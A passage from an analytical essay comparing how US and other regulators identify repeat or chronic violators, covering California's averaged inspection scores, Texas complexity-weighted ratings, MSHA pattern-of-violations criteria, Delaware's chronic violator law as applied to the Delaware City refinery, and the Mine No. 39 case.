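Part of this fall is reasonable, since five clean inspections are evidence that the operator has improved. But the order of the scores does not affect the average. A facility that scored 60, 35, 25, 0 and 0 over successive inspections has the same average of 24 as one that scored 0, 0, 25, 35 and 60, although the first is improving and the second is getting worse. The kind of inspection doesn't matter much either. A brief visit and a week-long one can each count as one inspection, and DTSC's *Violations Scoring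 Procedure Update* (2021) acknowledged that the regulations did not clearly specify the scope of an inspection.

The repeat uplift raises a facility's average slowly and only up to a limit. If inspectors find the same 6-point violation on every visit, its score rises to 7.5, then 9, then 12, where it stays, so the average can never exceed 12. A facility with no other violations could leave that fault unrepaired for a decade and remain "acceptable". The worst violation in the matrix, if found on every visit, scores 25 points, then 31.25, then 37.5, then 50 each time after that. The average is 35.9 after four inspections and does not reach 40 until the sixth.

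The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 575* (2021), as amended that April, would have replaced the average with the plain ten-year total, with bands starting at 100 and 250. According to the bill, averaging gave the most harmful facilities "diluted" scores because DTSC inspected them more often. Inspections per facility ranged from 1 to 26 between 2009 and 2019. Under the bill, the facility with 120 points would have stayed in the middle band until old violations dropped out of the look-back period, however many clean inspections it had.

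A plain total has the opposite problem, because it can rate many low-scoring inspections worse than a single high-scoring one. A facility with one inspection scoring 90 is well into the unacceptable band under the average but would have been acceptable under the bill. A facility with 26 inspections scoring 6 each has a total of 156, which would have put it in the middle band. DTSC's 2021 list of possible revisions included the use of the divisor to compare often-inspected and rarely inspected facilities, the number of years, the definition of an inspection and the treatment of changes in ownership. DTSC was still dividing by the number of inspections in 2024, when a court described the procedure. It took comments on revisions to the regulations from 23 January to 11 March 2026 (DTSC, 2026). The formula and bands given here come from the regulations that took effect in 2019.

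MSHA's first set of criteria suggests a solution because it combines a minimum count with a rate. If a facility had to exceed limits on both its total and its average, a single bad visit would not be enough to fail it. If exceeding either limit were enough, a facility with a very large total would fail no matter how many clean visits it had. The better choice depends on whether the regulator is more worried about false alarms or missed offenders.

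### Texas: dividing by complexity

Texas has already moved away from averaging over inspections. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) rates sites on their past five years and uses the ratings when it decides on permits, including their suspension and revocation. TCEQ's *Existing Formula for Site Ratings* records the method it used until 2012, which divided a site's points by the number of investigations plus one. TCEQ's *Adopted Formula for Site Ratings*, the replacement, counts each investigation as only a tenth and adds "complexity points". In outline, the rating is now

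(*V* + *R* − *A*) / (0.1*n* + *K*)

where *V* is the points for violations, criminal convictions and chronic excessive emissions, *R* is 500 if the site is a repeat violator and otherwise zero, *A* is credit for self-audits, *n* is the number of investigations that found nothing, and *K* is the complexity points. TCEQ rounds 0.1*n* up to a whole number. A site with 19 investigations used to have its rating cut to a twentieth of what it would have been with none. For a site with 20 complexity points, 19 clean investigations now cut it by only about 9 percent.

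Complexity points reflect a site's size and the types of permit it holds. A small petrol station might have five points, with three for being a small business, one for its tank registration and one for its underground tanks. A refinery, with many permits, outfalls and emission sources, can have more than 60 points. TCEQ's *Compliance History*, which explains changes the commission adopted after a comment period in 2025, sets the limit for a satisfactory rating at 60 for sites with fewer than 15 complexity points and 55 for sites with 15 or more. A higher score is unsatisfactory.

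The points for a violation depend on how serious it was and how the case ended. A major violation counts for 160 points if a court decides a contested case, 100 in an agreed order, and 80 in an agreed order in which the operator denies liability, so settling without admitting liability halves the points. If the operator has complied with the order, TCEQ reduces the violation's points by a quarter after two years, a half after three and three quarters after four. California's average has no such adjustment.

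TCEQ uses a separate count to identify repeat violators. It assigns 2 points for each minor violation, 10 for each moderate one and 50 for each major one, but only if it has found several violations of the same nature affecting the same medium, such as air or water, within five years. It then adds up the points across all media. A site with fewer than 15 complexity points becomes a repeat violator at 150 violation points, and the threshold rises in steps of 100 to 550 for sites with 60 or more complexity points. TCEQ chose the values so that five repetitions of a violation count as much as one violation of the next grade.

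A large site needs many violations to become a repeat violator, and dividing its score by its complexity points makes the test more lenient still. The following examples assume recent agreed orders without a denial of liability, and no clean investigations. A petrol station with three major violations of the same nature has 150 repeat points, which makes it a repeat violator with a rating of (300 + 500) ÷ 5 = 160, far above 60. A refinery with 60 complexity points becomes a repeat violator at 11 major violations, but its rating is (1,100 + 500) ÷ 60 = 26.7, well within the satisfactory range. It would need 29 major violations to be rated unsatisfactory.

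Industry groups argued that a large plant naturally accumulates more violations because it has more emission points and permit obligations. TCEQ agreed, adding that complex sites must report many of their own violations, while investigators find most of those at simpler sites. Adjusting for this is fair when measuring how well managers run a plant, but hard to defend when measuring danger, because people living near a refinery are exposed to everything it releases, however low its rate of violations per permit. The potential harm *M* from an incapable operator is also greater at a refinery than at a petrol station. Unless the losses from closing the refinery were proportionately greater too, this would justify acting on weaker evidence, but the formula requires stronger evidence.

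Better Brazoria, a community group, made this point by citing the chemical plant at Port Neches, which had more than 80 emissions events in the five years before an explosion there. TCEQ replied that counting moderate and minor violations would bring more sites with many violations into the repeat-violator review. The effect depends on how TCEQ responds to each event. At a site with 60 complexity points, 80 moderate violations in recent agreed orders would produce a rating of (4,800 + 500) ÷ 60, or 88, which is unsatisfactory. If TCEQ had only sent notices of violation, each would count for 4 points and lapse after a year, so 16 notices in the latest year would produce a rating of about 1.

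Notices are the usual outcome. In the 2024 fiscal year TCEQ issued 15,235 of them, compared with 1,083 administrative orders and 19 civil enforcement actions, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. Public Citizen wanted notices counted for the full five years rather than one. TCEQ answered that the statute sets the one-year limit, and that a repeat-violator designation is severe enough to justify counting only violations that have been through due process. The same argument arose over alleged violations in mining, with the opposite result.

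Violations that local governments find are missing too, unless they lead to a court judgment. The Harris County Attorney's Office described a concrete plant that had nearly twenty local notices but still held a satisfactory rating, so TCEQ renewed its permit for ten years while the county was suing the plant. TCEQ says it leaves out local findings because local governments need not report them and differ widely in how much they inspect. Including them would make a site's rating depend partly on its location, but without them the plant's rating did not reflect a dispute that the people deciding on the renewal had good reason to examine.

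### What the tests catch and what operators can do about it

Two imaginary operators show how differently these rules work, since no real plant falls under all of them. Each has four inspections in a year. Inspectors find the same moderately serious fault at the first operator every time, and the operator corrects it each time. At the second, one inspection finds 60 serious violations and the other three find nothing. The comparison uses 15 points per violation for California, before any uplift. For Texas, it uses 20 complexity points and moderate violations of one rule, all in agreed orders without a denial of liability.

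| Test | One fault, found four times | Sixty violations, found once |
|---|---|---|
| US mines | 4 citations, against a minimum of 50 | Meets the count and, at 700 hours, the rate; elevated orders and injuries decide |
| Surface coal | Mandatory review after the third inspection | No pattern, because only one inspection found violations |
| California | Average 21.6, conditionally acceptable | Average 225, unacceptable |
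| Texas | Rating 12, satisfactory | Rating about 195, unsatisfactory, and a repeat violator |

The mining and Texas tests depend on the volume of violations, so they would not flag the first operator, which has the same problem as Pilgrim. The surface coal test would flag the first operator but not the second, unless the director uses other powers. California's test would flag both, though it would have missed the first if the fault had scored 6 instead of 15.

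The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) can now classify an operator as a repeat violator for violations that all happened on one day, without any further violation after a warning. TCEQ used to count violations only if it had documented them on "separate occasions", and it treated each order as one occasion, so an operator that settled two illegal discharges in a single order had only one violation on its count. The new rule counts every violation. Industry groups wanted TCEQ to treat violations as the "same nature" only if they involved the same equipment and the same root cause. TCEQ declined, because it often cannot determine a root cause and regards finding one as the operator's job. It groups violations by the subsection of the rule that the operator broke, and its executive director can exempt a site when the circumstances do not warrant the repeat violator label.

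Operators respond to these tests mainly by disputing the violations and scores that go into them. BakerHostetler advised facilities in California to consider contesting both, because one bad inspection can affect the average for a decade. Safety-Kleen, which runs an oil and hazardous-waste plant in Newark, California, contested its scores while the plant was still in the best band. The plant's overall score was 17.36. DTSC had scored two violations from a 2019 inspection at 26.25, and the only two matrix entries that give that total are a 15 and a 6, each raised by 25 percent for a first repeat. The company challenged older inspections, going back to 2009, and persuaded a DTSC official to cut two scores to zero and lower others, which left the overall score at 14.86. It then sued, arguing that minor violations were pushing the plant towards 20.

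Safety-Kleen lost in the California Court of Appeal, which held in *Safety-Kleen of Cal., Inc. v. Dept. of Toxic Substances Control* (2024) that a Class I violation need not pose a significant threat to health or the environment. It is enough that the violation could, for example, lead to a release of waste or leave too little money to close the site. The court also allowed DTSC to reclassify eight older violations from Class II to Class I. An operator may therefore have left such a citation unchallenged years earlier because it had little effect at the time, and now find that it counts towards a permit score. Texas operators made a similar complaint about the use of moderate and minor violations that predated the 2023 law adding them to the count, and TCEQ rejected it.

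Disputes are slow and expensive. Operators can also try to influence their counts or scores before a violation becomes final. In Texas, operators that settle while denying liability receive fewer points. Delay has limited benefit because TCEQ counts from the date of the order, not the violation. Industry groups complained that emissions from 2018 to 2020, settled in 2025, would stay on a site's record until 2030. But an operator that delays an order until after its permit renewal keeps the violation out of that decision, except for any notice less than a year old. A site that is certified for its environmental management and enrolled in voluntary programmes can have its rating cut by up to a quarter, enough to turn an unsatisfactory 70 into a satisfactory 52.5.

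Some of these adjustments are useful. Texas subtracts points when an operator audits itself under a state law, discloses the violations it finds and receives immunity from penalties. It subtracts 10 points for a major violation, 4 for a moderate one and 1 for a minor one. In the earlier comparison between disclosure and concealment, this makes *D* negative, so an operator that cares only about its record would always disclose. But the reward is small. At a site with 20 complexity points, disclosing a major violation lowers the rating by half a point.

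Publishing the exact numbers lets operators track their own position, which is one of the main advantages of a numerical test. MSHA encourages mines close to the threshold to adopt a programme of corrections, and may postpone or withhold a notice if they do. But a mine with 52 serious citations can also see from the monthly figures that it needs only three downgraded to fall below 50. Its operator could fix the conditions that led to the citations or contest the classification of three of them, and no one could tell from the later count which it had done.

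Regulators keep the violation score separate from the permit decision. The Texas Water Code (Counsel Stack copy) requires TCEQ to specify when it may revoke a repeat violator's permit, but doesn't make revocation automatic. The California Code of Regulations' *Hazardous Waste Facility Permit Decisions* (2018) goes further by requiring DTSC to review a facility's whole compliance history before it issues, denies, changes, suspends or revokes a permit. The review includes the Class II and minor violations that the score omits. Where the information is readily available, it also includes public complaints, violations found by other agencies, how well the operator cooperated, and what the operator knew or intended when it broke the rules.

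## Tests of inability or unwillingness to comply

Some regulators judge whether violations show that an operator cannot or will not comply, instead of using a score. The two problems need different remedies, because higher fines won't improve an operator that lacks the money or skill to run its plant properly but might improve one that breaks rules to save money. Delaware's definition of a "chronic violator" covers both inability and unwillingness, while US surface mining law requires the regulator to prove that the operator was at fault.

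### Delaware's "chronic violator"

Delaware's Department of Natural Resources and Environmental Control (DNREC) adopted a regulation on chronic violators in 2004. An operator qualified as a chronic violator if it was unable to maintain compliance or had engaged in a pattern of wilful neglect or disregard. DNREC's *Chronic Violator Regulation* (2014), the order that repealed the regulation, reproduces its full text.

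The department's head, the Secretary, could review any operator at any time, and had to do so after three formal actions within five years. Administrative orders, court cases, negotiated settlements and most criminal convictions counted as formal actions. The three actions had to concern the same site, whoever owned it, or the same operator at different sites under one programme, such as air or hazardous waste.

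Because the trigger counted formal actions, minor citations couldn't set it off unless officials thought them worth an order or a settlement. But the count also depended on how the department handled violations. One order covering two years of violations counted as a single action, and notices of violation didn't count at all.

In a review, the Secretary had to consider twelve factors, to which the regulation assigned no weights. Some concerned the violations, such as the harm they caused or threatened, how long they lasted, how many were similar and how far they departed from the permit. Others concerned the operator, including whether it had acted wilfully or with gross negligence, how much it had gained financially, what it had done to prevent or limit harm, and whether it had reported violations within 15 days of discovering them.

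An operator that received the label could lose its permit. The Secretary could also order capital improvements or a new system for managing compliance, remedies that suit an operator that is willing to comply but unable to.

Delaware's legislature changed the process in August 2011 with *Senate Bill No. 92* (Delaware General Assembly, 2011). The state's Attorney General, whose office drafted the bill, said fines "cannot just be considered a cost of doing business" (Delaware Department of Justice, 2011). Under the Delaware Code (2017), the chronic violator label has a similar purpose and is also meant to deal with operators whose behaviour ordinary enforcement has failed to change.

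Counsel Stack's copy of the current statute defines a chronic violator as an operator that has "demonstrated an inability or unwillingness to comply" with at least one of DNREC's programmes. The Secretary can no longer designate a chronic violator alone and must file a complaint with the Environmental Appeals Board, then prove the case on the balance of the evidence.

| | 2004 regulation | Current statute |
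|---|---|---|
| When a review starts | Mandatory after three formal actions in five years, otherwise optional | Always optional |
| Who decides | The Secretary | The Environmental Appeals Board |
| Grounds | Inability, a pattern of wilful neglect, or a pattern of disregard | Inability or unwillingness; the criteria must include a pattern of wilful neglect or reckless disregard |

The better reading of the grounds is that the Board must consider whether an operator has shown a pattern of wilful neglect or reckless disregard, but need not find one to treat the operator as a chronic violator. The operator's lawyers could argue that the wording requires such a pattern. But the word "inability" would then have almost no effect, since a firm that tries hard with failing equipment is neither wilful nor reckless.

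DNREC repealed the 2004 regulation in February 2014, effective 1 April. Nobody attended the public hearing or sent a comment. DNREC reasoned that the new law set out the process and made the regulation moot. But the law had no equivalent of the three-action trigger, and it gave DNREC discretion to start a case "or not". It also allowed DNREC to write new regulations on the process, so the department could have tried to keep the trigger as a rule about when it would consider filing a complaint.

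Operators now get an independent decision, based on evidence they can challenge, before they are labeled chronic violators. But DNREC no longer has to review the worst records or announce each review, so when it takes no action against an operator, the public can't tell whether it considered the label and rejected it or never considered it.

The Delaware General Assembly amended the law again in July 2025 through *House Bill No. 210*, which removed "the state of mind of the violator" from the factors and added whether EPA ranks any violation as high priority. The bill also let DNREC appeal against the Board's decisions, which previously only an operator with the label could do. Removing the state-of-mind factor may change little, because the Board must still consider wilful neglect and reckless disregard, which are both states of mind. Other current factors are easier to observe, such as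 whether the operator has spent enough on maintenance and training and follows good engineering practice.

### Whether Delaware has used the label

In March 2014 Delaware filed its first chronic violator complaint, according to Delaware Public Media's *DNREC goes after Kent Co. company as "chronic violator"* (2014). The state could have used the label earlier, since the 2004 regulation had not required a complaint. The complaint was against Mike Davidson Enterprises, a recycling firm with more than 100,000 tons of waste on its site and violations going back to January 2010. DNREC had already revoked the firm's permit in August 2013. The complaint sought over $8 million to clear the site, plus fines.

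Delaware had also revoked permits for inability to comply before the 2004 regulation. In 1985 its environmental agency, DNREC, revoked several permits held by a Formosa Plastics factory because a "pattern of repeated violations" had shown that the company could not run it safely. OSMRE's *COALEX State Inquiry Report* (1992), a legal research note for state mining officials, records that a court refused to suspend the revocation while the company appealed. The state did not need the chronic violator label to revoke a permit in either case.

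The Delaware City refinery, owned by PBF Energy, is a harder case. It received more than 50 violations in ten years, according to WHYY's *New Castle County residents seek accountability from Delaware City Refinery, regulators*. In an April 2023 settlement, the refinery agreed to a plan to make two boilers more reliable. The boilers burn off carbon monoxide, and one serves the coker, which processes heavy oil. The equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from the coker's exhaust works only when that boiler is running, so sulphur dioxide escapes if the boiler stops while the coker keeps running.

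The boilers failed five times between June 2024 and June 2025. DNREC's *Notice of Administrative Penalty Assessment and Secretary's Order* (2025) listed 21 violations, including some from flaring, and imposed a $300,000 fine. The refinery appealed but later accepted the same fine, without admitting anything, in DNREC's *Amended Notice of Administrative Penalty Assessment and Secretary's Order on Consent* (2026).

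The longest of the five outages began when water leaked from corroded tubes in one section of the coker's boiler. The company capped seven tubes and planned to replace the section in 2027. In May 2026 the same section leaked again. The boiler was out of service for 24 days, and the refinery released 745 tons of sulphur dioxide, about four times the coker's annual limit. DNREC's *Notice of Administrative Penalty Assessment and Secretary's Order* (2026) set the fine at $960,000, the maximum. DNREC blamed the company for postponing the coker's maintenance shutdown and found that the company had benefited financially from running the coker during the repair.

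PBF has appealed this fine too. It called the order an "abuse of discretion" and said DNREC's wish to shut down the coker showed a poor grasp of refining, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026).

The repealed trigger would have required a review of the refinery before any of these boiler failures. DNREC announced a $950,000 settlement in July 2019 (DNREC, 2019). It issued another order in November 2019 and settled it in January 2020 (DNREC, 2020). Even if that order and its settlement count as one action, the April 2023 agreement was the third action in less than four years. By July 2026 DNREC had added the $960,000 fine and two consent orders, including the *Amended Notice of Conciliation and Secretary's Order on Consent* (2026).

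DNREC imposed both fines under its ordinary powers, which treat simultaneous violations as one violation per day. Delaware Code's *Penalties for chronic violators* (2026) allows a separate fine for each violation. The refinery broke two permit conditions in May 2026, so labeling it a chronic violator could at most have doubled the fine to $1.92 million. That would have mattered little to PBF, which reported a profit of $915 million for that quarter, or about $10 million a day. The label would have been more useful for the restrictions the Secretary can ask the Board to impose, which could have included a maintenance schedule for the boilers.

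There is good evidence that the refinery was unable to comply, since the same part failed a year after its repair and despite the 2023 plan. Unwillingness is more debatable. CBS News' *Lawmaker slams Delaware refinery that will increase emissions during repairs* reports that the speaker of Delaware's lower house accused the company of choosing to "delay necessary maintenance despite clear warnings". But PBF said it cut production during the 2026 repair at a cost of about $4.3 million. It also disputes whether the annual limit covers emissions that bypass the boiler, and a genuine disagreement about what a permit means makes wilful neglect harder to prove.

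The record justified a review, whatever the Board would have decided. In 2025 DNREC rejected calls to close the refinery during repairs because shutting it down could release more pollution. That risk is a reason not to revoke the permit, but it doesn't rule out the chronic-violator label, which can lead to milder measures. The violations have continued, and DNREC's online database lists another notice served on the refinery on 27 October 2026.

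### Proving fault in surface mining

To suspend or revoke a surface coal mining permit, the regulator has to show both a pattern of violations and that the operator caused them "willfully" or through "unwarranted failure" to comply. The 1977 surface mining law defines an unwarranted failure as one due to indifference, lack of diligence or lack of reasonable care. This is a lower standard than wilfulness because it covers operators who were careless but did not intend to break any rule.

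Congress considered a purely numerical test for surface mining permits. Under the House bill, three serious violations within 90 days of each other would have led to a stop-work order, and three such orders would have put the permit at risk. The *COALEX State Inquiry Report* (1985) from the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE) recounts that Congress chose the Senate version, which uses the phrase "pattern of violations" without defining it. A Senate committee explained that an operator should lose its permit only for conduct below the "standards of care and diligence" expected of operators that try to comply. OSMRE, which enforces the law, then considered a national or regional norm that would automatically trigger a show-cause order. It did not adopt one, and now uses inspection counts to decide when its director must review an operator.

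*Chestnut Coal Co. v. OSM* (1989) shows how the fault requirement can protect an operator. OSMRE sought to suspend or revoke Chestnut's permit over three violations within 12 months. The administrative law judge found that each was an isolated and unique event that the company corrected on time and that did little or no environmental damage. OSMRE had therefore failed to prove a pattern combined with an unwarranted failure to comply. The judge allowed evidence of violations from before the 12 months because it could help show whether the operator was at fault.

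For this decision, the judge drew on an OSMRE field office memorandum with nine criteria for identifying a pattern of violations, including the cause of each violation, whether it was isolated, its effect on the environment, and how suspending the permit would improve the environment. The last criterion has little to do with whether a pattern exists, but it helps in deciding whether a suspension would do any good.

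OSMRE had lost an earlier case, against RWR Development and Debcon Coal, for a related reason. In 1981 the judge reviewed every violation from a 12-month period and heard from the inspectors who had cited them. The record supported several violations, but there were doubts about an inspector's credibility, and OSMRE had not shown enough negligence to outweigh the testimony of its own witnesses. OSMRE won its case against Golden Chip Coal in 1987, in which it listed 12 notices and orders. The company neither answered nor asked for a hearing, which made fault easy to establish, and the judge revoked its permit.

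A few violations can make a pattern if they have the same cause. Harlan-Cumberland Coal had discharged black waste water into the same stream four times in ten months, but it produced letters showing that the state did not regard its earlier discharges as a pattern. According to OSMRE's *COALEX State Inquiry Report* (1986), a federal judge answered in 1986 that if four such offences did not qualify, it was "difficult to perceive" what would. Although the case concerned a stop-work order rather than a permit, it is a useful comparison with Chestnut because Harlan-Cumberland had only one more violation but had repeated the same offence.

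The refinery's five boiler outages could be argued either way under this approach. The company traced the first to a fan that tripped, probably because of a thunderstorm, and the second to a loose wire on an emergency stop. In the third, the same fan stopped because a damper had failed. The fourth followed a mistake by staff switching between two fans, and the fifth was the corroded tubes. The company made a different correction after each. A judge who followed *Chestnut Coal* might see five isolated events, although the size of the releases would count against the company. DNREC saw a reliability plan that wasn't working. The 2026 leak makes DNREC's view more convincing because it repeated an earlier failure in the same section of the same boiler.

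### Breaches and reliability in nuclear licensing

German nuclear law allows revocation without fault. Under section 17 of the Atomic Energy Act, the authority may revoke a licence for one significant breach or for repeated lesser ones. The same clause covers an operator that breaches a condition added after licensing and does not correct the breach within a reasonable time. The wording leaves it unclear whether operators also get a chance to correct the other kinds of breach. If they do, an operator that promptly corrects every breach is safe from revocation under this clause however often the breaches recur, as under Minnesota's main pollution rule. If they do not, repeated breaches alone can be grounds for revocation.

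Section 17 also allows revocation when one of the original licence requirements is no longer met and the operator does not correct this within a reasonable time. For a nuclear plant, those requirements include the operator's reliability. A long record of breaches can therefore count as evidence against the operator, much as it does in Delaware, even if no single breach was significant.

US regulators can make the same judgement when a licence comes up for renewal. In *Hamlin Testing Laboratories v. AEC* (1966), a federal appeals court upheld the Atomic Energy Commission's refusal to renew a licence for radioactive materials because of the holder's poor record. An applicant may also have to prove that it has changed. When Pennsylvania refused Vernon Paul a permit for a coal waste site in the 1980s, the state's appeals board gave him a hearing, but he had to prove that he now had "the ability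 and intention to comply". In a revocation case like Chestnut's, the agency has the burden of proof, so the same record may be enough to refuse a new permit but not to revoke an existing one.

### Judgement compared with counting

Unlike a count of violations, judgement lets a regulator consider causes. The regulator can distinguish Chestnut's three unrelated violations from Harlan-Cumberland's repeated discharges, and can give less weight to a violation caused by a fan tripping in a storm than to one caused by tubes corroding because nobody had cleaned them. Judgement is also harder to game, because an operator facing a general assessment of its record doesn't know how many violations it would need to remove.

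Operators can still influence a judgement by promising improvements, replacing managers or settling on favourable terms. In several mining settlements, OSMRE agreed not to use past violations as evidence of a pattern as long as the company complied with the settlement. Delaware's statute prevents this by requiring the Secretary to consider alleged violations that ended in a settlement, even if the settlement released the operator from liability. The refinery's July 2026 consent order could therefore still count towards the label.

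Judgement is also slower, because someone has to examine the circumstances of each violation. The RWR case took about eight months from the show-cause order to the decision. In Delaware, the department must prepare a case for the Board and exchange evidence with the operator before anyone can apply the label, and the operator can then appeal to a court.

Officials may also reach different conclusions from similar facts. Kentucky's regulator and the federal judge disagreed about Harlan-Cumberland. In December 2025 DNREC decided that economic benefit was not a factor in its fine for the refinery's violations, including an 18-day outage during which the coker kept running. Seven months later it found that the refinery had benefited financially from a similar outage. DNREC mentioned the postponed maintenance in the second order, which may explain the change, but the company could reasonably ask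 why the agency had not counted any benefit from running the coker in the first case.

The greatest weakness is that officials may never make the judgement. Labelling an operator a chronic violator takes more work than issuing an ordinary fine and brings in little extra money, so DNREC has good reason to keep issuing fines. Numerical criteria do not solve this problem on their own, since MSHA enforced no pattern notices for years even after it began screening mines by computer. The 2004 regulation was a sensible compromise, because three formal actions obliged the Secretary to examine the operator but did not decide the outcome. However, it needed a deadline, because DNREC had to report on each review's progress every six months but could do so indefinitely without reaching a decision.

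## Weighing repeated violations against substantial compliance

An operator can argue that it follows the rules in every way that matters, whether the regulator counts violations or judges the operator as a whole. Lawyers call this substantial compliance. The term has a general legal meaning and a more exact one that US regulators wrote for nursing homes.

Under general law, someone who departs from the wording of a rule has substantially complied if they still achieved its purpose. Suppose a permit requires a chemical plant to report any leak by fax within an hour, and the manager telephones the duty officer after ten minutes but never sends the fax. A court applying the doctrine could excuse the missing fax because the regulator learned of the leak in time to act. A fax sent the next day, however complete, would have defeated the rule's purpose. The doctrine suits duties like this one,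 whose purpose is easy to state apart from the wording. It works poorly for numerical limits, because nobody can show that a discharge of 11 milligrams served the purpose of a 10-milligram limit without reopening the debate over where to set the limit.

The nursing-home definition applies to homes that take money from Medicare or Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes for older and poorer people. Under federal regulations (42 CFR 488.301, eCFR), a home is in substantial compliance if its deficiencies pose no greater risk to residents than "the potential for causing minimal harm", so a home can fail without having hurt anyone.

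Inspectors grade each deficiency by its severity and by whether it is isolated, part of a pattern or widespread. Only severity determines whether the home is in substantial compliance. A home can be compliant with a widespread deficiency that could cause only minimal harm, but not with an isolated one that could cause more. The spread of a deficiency affects what the home must do about it. Under the remedies rule in eCFR, a home must submit a plan of correction for a minimal-harm deficiency found in many rooms, but not for an isolated one.

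A nursing home that falls out of substantial compliance has six months to recover before it loses its Medicare agreement, according to an older decision of the Department of Health and Human Services. Under that deadline alone, a home that recovers in month five and slips again in month eight would keep its agreement. The Long Term Care Community Coalition (2021), which campaigns for residents, stresses that the rules call for continued rather than "cyclical" compliance, and that homes must monitor themselves so that corrections last.

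US mining law applies a similar standard to mines that have already received a pattern notice. The notice can stay in force until a full inspection finds no serious violations, though minor ones may remain. A mine can have dozens of serious violations a year without receiving a first notice, so the stricter standard applies only to mines that have failed the looser one.

### Why a high percentage is not enough

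One dangerous fault is enough to make a nursing home noncompliant, however many other requirements it meets. A 2022 decision of the Department of Health and Human Services repeats the federal definition of noncompliance as "any deficiency" that takes a home out of substantial compliance. Under the same standard, an operator that met 398 of its 400 permit conditions, or 99.5 percent, could still be noncompliant.

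A compliance percentage gives a fire door and a filing deadline the same weight. It also depends on how officials drafted the permit. If they split one annual reporting duty into twelve monthly ones, the operator has eleven more requirements that are easy to meet, and its percentage can rise without the site becoming any safer. Percentages of time can also mislead, since a gas detector that works 95 percent of the time is out of action for about 18 days a year.

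A high compliance rate is still evidence about the operator. A firm that meets 398 conditions and fails two probably has competent staff and a working compliance system, which counts against a finding that it is unable to comply. But the same record makes the two failures harder to excuse if they recur, because the firm has shown that it can comply when it tries.

### Arguments for leniency

An operator can point out that it corrected each violation as soon as an inspector found it. Congress rejected this defense as a complete answer when it wrote the 1977 mining law, because the Scotia mine had also corrected its violations. MSHA quotes the Senate report, which concluded that where a pattern exists, "the mere abatement of violations as they are cited is insufficient".

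Prompt correction deserves credit when the repair removes the cause, but a short period without faults is weak evidence that it has. Suppose a fault has occurred at random about once every three months. Even if the latest repair did nothing, there is a 37 percent chance of no fault in the next three months, a 14 percent chance of none in six, and a 5 percent chance of none in nine. The regulator should therefore wait about three of the old intervals before treating the record alone as proof that the repair worked. The wait can be shorter if the operator has replaced the faulty design, as Entergy eventually did with Pilgrim's relief valves, because the replacement is a separate reason to expect a better result.

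Regulators usually reply that the same cause keeps recurring, but that also needs proof. Two stoppages of the same boiler may have unrelated causes. A failed repair is weaker evidence against an operator that investigated properly and found a real fault, but missed a second one hidden behind it, than against an operator that replaced the nearest part and restarted.

Operators may also describe their violations as isolated, an argument that worked for Chestnut Coal. In 1985 MSHA suggested looking at whether a mine's serious violations were common to one hazard, or whether violations throughout the mine pointed to an underlying problem. The argument should fail in either case, because a mine with recurring roof violations has a problem with its roof, and a mine with unrelated serious violations in every section may have nobody looking for them. It is most convincing when the violations are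 few, they have separate causes, and a search has found no similar faults elsewhere on the site.

A lack of injuries supports an operator's case only if a dangerous violation would probably have hurt someone by now. Suppose a port uses a crane with its overload cut-out disconnected. After 20 lifts without an accident, the accident rate could plausibly still be as high as 14 percent per lift. After 10,000 accident-free lifts, it is unlikely to exceed 0.03 percent, though that rate would still mean about three accidents in the next 10,000. An injury-free record is therefore useful evidence about frequent, small harms but nearly useless for rare disasters, which are the main reason for requiring permits in high-risk industries.

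A large, complex site will have more violations than a small one, and MSHA accepts that the number of violations that makes a pattern at one mine may not make one at another. An operator's argument that size explains its violations succeeds if its rate, adjusted for exposure, is close to that of its peers. Size doesn't excuse the loss of a critical safeguard, meaning one whose failure leaves nothing else to prevent a serious accident, and if anything, more people depend on that safeguard at a large site.

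Operators often answer that a backup would have worked. That is a good answer unless the same neglect could have disabled the backup too. That was the worry at Pilgrim, where the two valves that failed came from the same set.

False reports undermine any argument that an operator has substantially complied, because the regulator learns from the operator's own records how many duties it met, how quickly it made repairs and whether anyone was hurt. A deliberately false entry shows that the operator is unwilling to comply. An entry that is wrong because nobody checked is less blameworthy, but it gives the regulator the same reason to stop relying on the other records until someone has verified them.

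### Mine No. 39

In February 2024 the Department of Labor announced that Mine No. 39, an underground coal mine in McDowell County, West Virginia, met the criteria for a pattern of violations. Twin State Mining ran the mine, and the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs controlled it. Inspectors had cited 87 serious violations in the year to 31 October 2023, a rate of 9.11 per 100 inspection hours, compared with a national average of 2.90 for underground coal mines.

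Size could not explain the difference. The figures imply about 955 hours of inspection, and an average underground coal mine would have had about 28 serious violations in that time.

A section foreman had also drowned there during the same twelve months, on 18 August 2023, while installing a water line for a pump. The Mine Safety and Health Administration at first attributed the death to medical causes, but its *August 18, 2023 Fatality* records that the agency counted it as a mining death after the death certificate gave drowning as the cause.

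The Mine Safety and Health Administration found in its final report that the company had not followed its ventilation plan, which required it to keep water from building up where it affected safe travel. Investigators measured water and mud up to 22 inches deep, and witnesses said the water had reached the foreman's waist before the accident. A company examiner had checked the area the day before and four times before that without recording any hazard, although the investigators concluded that the conditions had existed for an extended period. Electricians had also recorded their examinations of the pump without reporting any of its faults, including a circuit breaker that would not trip.

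MSHA cited the company for an inadequate examination and did not allege that anyone had falsified the records. For weighing compliance, though, these records are more worrying than the water, because mine operators rely on examinations to find their own violations between inspections.

The federal and state accounts differ on the cause of the death. West Virginia Office of Miners' Health, Safety and Training's *Report of Fatality* (2023) puts the depth of water and mud at eight to ten inches, lists heart disease as a contributing factor and concludes that the root cause "remains unclear". State inspectors found eleven violations and classed them as non-contributory. The federal investigators could not explain why the foreman fell either, and the medical examiner's report did not point to an electric shock. It is therefore not proven that the violations killed him, but the investigation did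 show that serious hazards had gone unreported.

The case also shows how little a good injury record can prove. In 2022 the mine's rate of lost-time injuries was 0.64, compared with a national average of 3.22 for mines of its type. MSHA calculates this rate per 200,000 hours worked, so at a mine with about 126 miners, 0.64 represents roughly one injury, and five would have matched the national average. The state's report on the 2023 death lists four lost-time accidents and a rate of 3.80.

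MSHA nevertheless postponed the pattern notice after reviewing mitigating circumstances. The mine met the criteria again in the next screening, which covered the year to 30 April 2024. In July the Department of Labor announced that MSHA had reviewed mitigating circumstances and decided that a notice was "not warranted". Neither announcement described the circumstances.

The July decision has a reasonable defence. Half of the second screening period overlapped with the first, and only its last three months came after the postponement. A mine that had improved sharply over the winter could still have met the criteria because of violations from the previous summer. No mine met them in the next screening, so Mine No. 39 had by then fallen below at least one threshold in each set. But it could have done that by receiving fewer elevated orders, even if its serious violations had not fallen. An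 outsider can't tell whether MSHA recognised a real improvement or excused a chronic violator.

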